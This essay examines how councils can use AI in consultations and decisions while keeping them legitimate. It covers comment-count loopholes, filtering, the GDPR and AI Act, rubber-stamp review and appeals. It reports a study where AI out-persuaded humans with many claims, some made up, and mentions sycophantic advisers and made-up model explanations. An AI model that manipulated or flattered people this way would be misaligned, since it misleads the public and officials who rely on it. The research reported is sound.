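Comment counts can mislead, depending on what they include. Until September 2026, the US government's comment website let commenters say how many people they were writing for and added those numbers to its totals. Marcum and Haddad (2026) report in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that newspapers cited 500,000 comments on one proposal when the true count was just over 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question asking for this number about two months after Marcum and Haddad publicised the flaw, though they don't know whether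 their work prompted the change. They could date the change by comparing archived copies of the site's code because the code was public.

Filtering consultation responses needs the same openness. According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, the British vaping consultation had nearly 28,000 responses left after the department removed the fraudulent ones. The department appears to have had good reason to remove them, but a dishonest operator could use the same step to discard responses from genuine opponents. Stokel-Walker argues that once a government uses AI to filter submissions for an important decision, the filter becomes part of how the decision is made. A council should therefore publish how many responses it excluded, why, and what the result would have been with them included.

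For a language model, the equivalent is to publish the instructions, the exact version of the model and a log of its inputs and outputs. An outside group chosen by someone other than the operator can then repeat the analysis. Suppose the group runs it ten times and counts between 410 and 430 comments about safety each time, but the council reported 520. That difference is too large to be ordinary variation, and the council should have to explain it. The water review showed that computing costs are a poor reason to skip reruns.

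Publishing the logs can also expose personal information, and a campaign that knows the instructions can write comments to suit them. The council can lodge the instructions with an auditor before the consultation opens and publish them when it closes. Staff need to remove names and other identifying details from the logs, which takes time and may mean that only the auditor can do an exact rerun.

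Suppliers are hard for a council to oversee because they can change a model without the council's knowledge. Stokel-Walker reports a warning from Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics, that outages, sudden model changes or a supplier's leverage could alter decisions if AI becomes central to the process. A council can avoid unannounced changes by running its own copy of an openly available model, but it then has to maintain the software and may have to accept a weaker model.

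### Persuasion by AI

An AI system can also change people's preferences before anyone counts them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift in points, compared with people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

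| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top scorers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

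AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

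Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so a campaign may find it much harder to hold a voter's attention for 14 minutes. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade, so the results show what a campaign's chatbot could do, or a council's assistant if someone changed its instructions, but not how an ordinary assistant behaves.

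The decay is a reason to leave time between participants' conversations with an AI and their vote. A council that polls residents the same afternoon may record a shift in opinion that will mostly have faded before the decision takes effect. The council could also limit the length of the AI's messages, although people who spoke to an AI with this limit felt they had learned less. Labelling messages as AI-generated is worth doing for honesty, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research has not found that labels make messages less persuasive.

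An AI adviser can be sycophantic and confirm what an official already thinks, but it can also change her mind with more claims than she can check. Checking 37 claims at five minutes each would take about three hours. Knowing the subject may not protect her much, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. She can write down her view and reasons before the conversation. She can then ask for no more than three arguments with sources, and have a colleague who didn't see the conversation check them.

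Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides had the same AI, suppliers could still influence the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A council can test for this by asking a model to make the case for each option and checking whether it refuses one or argues it badly.

Some defences weaken others. A random panel keeps out floods of comments, but it leaves manipulators fewer people to persuade. If a panel of 100 splits 55 to 45, changing six minds reverses the result, while the same split in a town of 10,000 voters would take 501. Keeping the members' names secret until they have voted protects them, but then the public can't check that the council chose them at random. An independent auditor who watches the draw can vouch for it without publishing the names. Small councils may struggle to pay for an auditor. IBTimes UK reports in *AI Bots Made Up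 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid* that researchers on the vaping case also consider small councils the most exposed, because they lack specialist screening. These councils would probably do better to share an auditor and a screening service than to buy their own.

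## Making a decision that people have reason to accept

A council can consult honestly, forecast the effects of its options well, and still make a decision that many local people hate. Suppose it votes to close the care home that loses £400,000 a year. The home's 30 residents and their families will be worse off, and nothing the council says is likely to make them agree. The decision can still be legitimate if they have reason to accept that the council had the right to make it and did so properly.

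Whether a decision is legitimate is a separate question from whether people think it is. Residents may trust a council that secretly miscounts votes, or lose trust in one that counts correctly because of a rumour. Officials need to care about both questions. People resist decisions they don't see as legitimate, or stop taking part, and any trust they place in decisions that aren't legitimate is mistaken.

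Political scientists often divide legitimacy into three parts, which *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) calls input, throughput and output. Input is about who has a say, which for the care home means whether families, staff and taxpayers could influence the decision, directly or through the councillors they elect. Throughput is about how the procedure runs, such as whether the council published its figures and answered objections. Output is about results, which here means whether the closure saves the money and the residents end up well cared for. AI can improve one part and damage another. A better forecast of what happens to residents after a move improves output, but throughput gets worse if nobody can find out how the model treated the families' objections.

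### The argument for following the better decider

The most serious case for letting AI decide rests on results:

1. Officials hold power over people who can't opt out, so they owe those people the best decisions they can reasonably make.
2. This duty covers their methods as well as their effort. A surgeon who works hard with an outdated technique has let her patient down if a better one was available.
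3. Suppose somebody shows that an AI system decides better than officials do.
4. Officials should then follow it, unless they have an overriding reason not to.

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends a principle close to the second step. He argues that it is presumptively unjust to seriously harm people through incompetent political decisions, and that we should replace an incompetent method with a competent one. He was thinking of badly informed voters, but the principle applies equally to ministers who are badly informed.

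Errors in human judgment give this argument plenty of support. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political experts' forecasts, he found that confidence rose with expertise but accuracy did not, and that the experts struggled to beat even crude statistical extrapolations. Officials and donors also misread evidence. The Gates Foundation put $1.7 billion into creating small schools after research found that the best schools were often small. But the worst schools were often small too, because averages vary more when there are fewer pupils.

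In a mild version of the argument, officials only have to consult the system before deciding. That is hard to oppose if the system has a good record and costs little. The strong version, in which they have to follow the system, depends on the third step.

Suppose researchers test a system on 100 past closures of care homes. It correctly predicts whether the closure saved money and whether residents' health suffered in 80 cases, while officials do so in 60. This is a good reason to use its forecasts, but not yet to follow its recommendations, which also depend on how it weighs savings against harm to residents. The researchers could grade the recommendations against a welfare function or a panel's verdicts, but then only people who accept that function or trust that panel would consider the system better.

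This reply doesn't defeat the argument in every case. If two contractors offer the same care and one charges less, everyone can agree which choice is better, and an official who ignores the system's advice should explain why. The same is true when one option ranks first under every set of weights that anyone in the debate would defend. But most decisions that divide a town are not like this. People also change their goals as they argue. A council that set out to save money might learn that families most fear residents being separated from their friends, and decide to look for a home that can take residents in groups. A system still set to minimise cost would not take those friendships into account when recommending a home.

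### Why a summary of opinion cannot replace a vote

A defender of the strong version could answer that the system should learn the weights from the public. In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, a computer interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country. An AI that read everybody's views in their own words would have far more information than that computer gets from its interview, and arguably more than an election provides. Revel and Pénigaud give several reasons why such a system shouldn't replace voting.

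Revel and Pénigaud start by denying that there is a single collective will for the system to find. Different reasonable procedures produce different results from the same people, as the three welfare programmes showed. Claiming otherwise is also dangerous, because a government that says it has measured exactly what the people want can tell its opponents that they are resisting their own will. Revel and Pénigaud therefore compare AI summaries to a compass, which helps a group find its way without fixing the route.

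Their next reason is that citizens are owed equal control and need to be able to see that they have it. Voting is crude, but everybody knows that each person's vote counts once, and knows that everybody else knows it. A language model turns thousands of comments into a summary by a process that nobody can follow, so nobody can confirm that it treated the comments equally. Asking the model to explain the summary doesn't help much, because its explanation may be made up.

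Even if few voters understand the Schulze method, or how their country turns votes into seats, anyone who doubts the result can recount the ballots under the published rule, and an honest recount will give the same answer. Running a language model again on 10,000 comments may give a different summary, and even an identical summary wouldn't show that every comment had the same influence.

People who lose must also be able to demand reasons from someone who will stand by what they say. Revel and Pénigaud draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that a church, a union or a state can keep to a coherent position, so that others know what to expect from it. Revel and Pénigaud think language models can't do this, because they produce plausible justifications for whatever someone asks them to justify. This part of their argument may not last, because a fixed model with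 published instructions could turn out to be more consistent than a divided cabinet.

A more durable problem is that voters can't sanction a model. They can remove the councillor who closed the care home, and knowing this gives her a reason to listen to them beforehand. The council can change its model supplier, but that doesn't give the families anyone who must answer for the closure. Similarly, nobody can speak for a summary of public opinion that a model made from comments typed into a website, because the people who wrote them never formed a group. Members of a citizens' assembly who have met for months, by contrast, can defend their proposals as their own.

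Finally, Revel and Pénigaud fear that people would defer blindly to a system they considered superintelligent, since nobody would feel qualified to object. That is too pessimistic when people can see the results. A patient doesn't need to understand surgery to avoid a surgeon whose operations keep failing, and a council could stop using a system whose forecasts keep turning out wrong. The fear is more justified when people can't judge the results without the system's help or disagree about what a good result would be.

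### How people react when AI takes part

These arguments concern what makes a decision legitimate, while experiments can show whether people perceive it as legitimate. Most experiments find that this perception depends a great deal on whether AI helps people decide or decides for them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications and found more support for AI that extends what people can do than for AI that replaces their judgment. However, only 21 of the publications covered public administration, and over a quarter of all 251 were about the United States.

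An earlier experiment, published in 2020 by two of the three researchers behind the energy study, tested this distinction on a political decision, the European Union's annual budget. In it, 572 members of a German volunteer panel read one of three descriptions of how the EU sets its budget. In the first, politicians decided; in the second, an AI system proposed a budget and politicians passed it; in the third, the system decided alone. Everyone saw the same division of the money. The table compares the two arrangements with AI to politicians alone, on scales from 1 to 5.

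| What people rated | AI proposes, politicians decide | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' say in the decision | 0.26 lower | 0.49 lower |
| Fairness of the procedure | No clear difference | 0.35 lower |
| Chance of achieving the goals | No clear difference | 0.22 lower |
| Acceptance of the decision | No clear difference | 0.35 lower |

Because the budget was identical, the lower acceptance in the last row must come from how people thought the EU had reached it. The volunteers rated politicians only 1.9 out of 5 for giving citizens a say, so the AI that decided alone did worse than an arrangement that already rated poorly on this. The volunteers were more educated than the German public, and the description they read said only that the system used all available data to get the best results, without saying what "best" meant.

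In the energy study, Lünich and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with 1,205 Germans, chosen to match the population by age, gender and education. In the summer of 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, participants read about choosing sites for wind turbines. Either a citizens' council or an AI system proposed the sites, and a regional authority made the final decision. Participants rated the citizens' council slightly higher for giving people a say, but their ratings for procedure and results did not detectably differ. Quoting a minister who called energy a weapon did not detectably change the comparison.

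AI came strikingly close to a council of citizens, but the design can't isolate the effect of AI, because the two descriptions also differed in how the public took part. People also sound far more hostile when they are asked a general question than when they are given a concrete description. Lünich and colleagues cite a German survey in which only about 15 per cent favoured using AI in political decisions.

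AI may also put people off taking part before a process begins. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, described public discussions to 1,850 Germans and varied whether a human or an AI did a job such as summarising, moderating or translating. Each person rated six of twelve jobs. When AI did the job, interest in taking part fell by 0.30 points from an average of about 4, and ratings of the discussion's quality fell by 0.29. These effects are small, about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. People were particularly wary of AI that summarised contributions or organised arguments, the jobs for which researchers have the highest hopes. They were as happy for AI to check facts as for a human to.

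People who saw large benefits and few risks in AI were about equally willing to join either kind of discussion, and the reluctance came from everyone else. Suppose a council invites 1,000 people to an assembly run by AI, and half of them distrust the technology. If 12 per cent of the trusting half and 8 per cent of the distrustful half accept, the assembly will have 60 members who trust AI and 40 who don't. Recruiting by age and education wouldn't correct the imbalance, because attitudes to AI aren't closely related to either. The council could ask about attitudes to AI when it selects members, or offer a version of the process with human facilitators.

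Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured reactions to a description of such a system, and people may like it more once they try it. Participants who used the Habermas Machine preferred its statements to those of human mediators. But most people have to decide whether to accept an invitation before they have tried the system.

### Whether the losers accept the result

The hardest test of a procedure is whether people who didn't get what they wanted accept it. Political scientists call this acceptance losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* describes an experiment on it with 181 American online workers, who voted on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign applicants. Every participant then learned that all three decisions had gone against them.

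The researchers varied two things. About half the participants had first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. About half the participants saw a map that placed other people by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. Those who saw the map had to open three profiles, one from each part of the range of predicted support, where they could read about the person's experiences and hear them in the person's own voice.

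| Effect of seeing the map and profiles | Change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 |
| Trust in the process | 0.71 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 |

The last two results are uncertain (p = 0.06 for each). Participants did not change their views on the policies, so the extra trust didn't come from agreeing with the outcome. The interview made people feel 0.51 standard deviations more heard, but it did not clearly raise their trust. It also seems to have weakened the effect of the map, which raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had done the interview. The researchers suggest that these people felt more invested and took defeat harder. If so, a council that invites people to share their experiences should be ready to show what it did with them.

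More troublingly, the researchers simulated the decisions and chose which people appeared on the map so that average support matched the result. Whether participants favoured or opposed the minimum wage, they saw a crowd that mostly disagreed with them. This kept the experience similar for everyone, but it means that trust rose after people saw a selected picture of public opinion, which a dishonest government could also present. The comparison group saw no tally or profiles, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hearing from people from the effect of seeing how others leaned.

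In interviews afterwards, participants asked for things that would make such manipulation harder, including vote counts, reasons for the outcome and a trustworthy outside check. One participant rejected a majority as a reason, because it didn't show whether the policy was good for business.

No survey of this kind can establish that a decision is legitimate. If 90 per cent of a town were happy with a system that ignored tenants, the tenants would still have reason to complain. The people in these experiments also had little or nothing at stake when they were asked about budgets, wind turbines and wages. The experiments are much more useful for warning officials how a process will look than for deciding whether it is fair.

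### Who signs, and what the public learns

The simplest way to keep someone accountable is to have a named person or elected body sign the decision. Whoever signs needs the power to refuse the system's advice, and enough time and information to use that power. Voters, or somebody answerable to them, must be able to remove whoever signed. For the care home, the council would vote on the decision instead of having the analyst who ran the model sign it.

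The council should then publish its reasons in a form that the families can dispute:

- the forecasts it relied on, with their sources and likely errors
- how it weighed the savings against the harm to residents, and who chose those weights
- the best objection it received and why it didn't prevail
- what the AI system did, what it recommended and where the council departed from it

The last item should appear even when the system only gave advice. In 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often asked AI services for a second opinion. Critics objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. He still made the decisions, but the public could not tell how much the answers had influenced him.

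Officials have a motive to hide their use of AI, because the German experiments suggest that mentioning it can make a process less popular. Hiding it might make a decision seem more legitimate, but it makes the decision less legitimate in fact because people lose the chance to object. If disclosure would cause an outcry, that is useful information about whether the council should be using the system for that job.

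### What the law requires

European law regulates decisions about individuals more closely than advice on general policy. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people have a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Having a human make the final decision doesn't always avoid this rule. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a person's credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

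The EU's AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing who is eligible for essential public benefits and influencing how people vote in an election or referendum. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. The Act does not list general policy advice as high-risk. These requirements would therefore normally apply to a model that decides which families receive rent support, but not to one that advises a council on whether to fund rent support at all, although that advice could affect many more people.

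The Act also requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act's duties take effect in stages, so an authority has to check which ones already apply to it. In the UK, government policy requires central departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public.

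So a council will have to set its own rules for most policy advice. It could reasonably hold itself to the high-risk standard whenever a decision would be hard to reverse.

### When a signature becomes a rubber stamp

Rules like these assume that human reviewers exercise their own judgment. A review becomes a rubber stamp when the reviewer would approve almost anything the system proposed. Heavy workloads and fear of blame can cause this, and laziness is seldom the main reason. An official with 400 recommendations to approve in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. She may also know that she will have to explain herself alone if she wrongly overrules the system, but can blame the software if she follows it and it is wrong.

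The share of recommendations that officials reject means little without knowing how often the system is wrong. Rejecting 2 per cent is about right if the system is wrong 2 per cent of the time, but alarming if it is wrong 15 per cent of the time. Speed is not conclusive either, since the Scottish officials who checked Consult's labels worked fast but still corrected many of them.

An office that handles many similar cases can run better tests, such as hiding the system's recommendation in a random 100 cases. Suppose officials reach the system's answer in 75 of these, but approve 98 per cent of its recommendations when they can see them. The system is then changing the outcome in roughly 23 cases out of 100. It may be correcting the officials' mistakes, so somebody independent should examine the cases where the officials and the system disagree.

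The other test is to plant errors. A supervisor inserts 20 recommendations with a clear mistake, such as a wrong income, and withdraws them before they affect anyone. If the reviewers catch 17, they are reading the files, but if they catch only 3, the office should either give them more time or admit that the system is making the decisions.

A council closes a particular care home only once, so it can't calculate rates, but it can examine how the decision was made. It can check whether the councillors saw more than one option, whether anyone wrote down a view before reading the system's advice, and whether the person who signed can explain the main reason without notes and name a fact that would have changed her mind. If she can't, the reasons probably came from someone or something else. The council can also check when the reasons were written, since Revel and Pénigaud warn against using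 AI to rationalise political outcomes after the event.

Some remedies require few resources. A council can require a written reason for following the system as well as for overruling it, so that agreeing is no longer easier than disagreeing. It can also ask one member to argue against the recommendation.

### Appeals, and when to leave the system out

An appeal is the last protection for people who lose, and it works only if it can change something. The families might say that the council got a fact wrong, for example by counting places in a nearby home that has since closed, or that it broke its own procedure by ignoring their evidence. Or they might accept the facts and the procedure but think that the council cares too little about frail people. An independent reviewer can settle the first two complaints. Councillors and, in the end, voters should decide the third, because a reviewer who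 imposed her own weights would be taking over the decision.

The reviewer should not rely on the model that produced the advice, because it would probably repeat its mistake. She also needs the power to suspend the closure during her review, since winning an appeal is little use to a resident who has already moved. If the council can reverse a policy, such as a speed limit, opponents can use the published forecast to reopen the argument. When the council expected ten fewer injuries a year and there are only two fewer, they can do this without proving that anyone acted badly.

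A council should not use the system even for advice if nobody on the staff can check the claims that matter most, if the supplier won't allow the council to disclose what the system did, or if the decision will take effect before anyone could appeal and a mistake would do lasting harm. A model's recommendation also adds no evidence when the only open question is whose interests should give way. Councillors who can't yet defend either answer to the families would do better to postpone the vote and talk to them.
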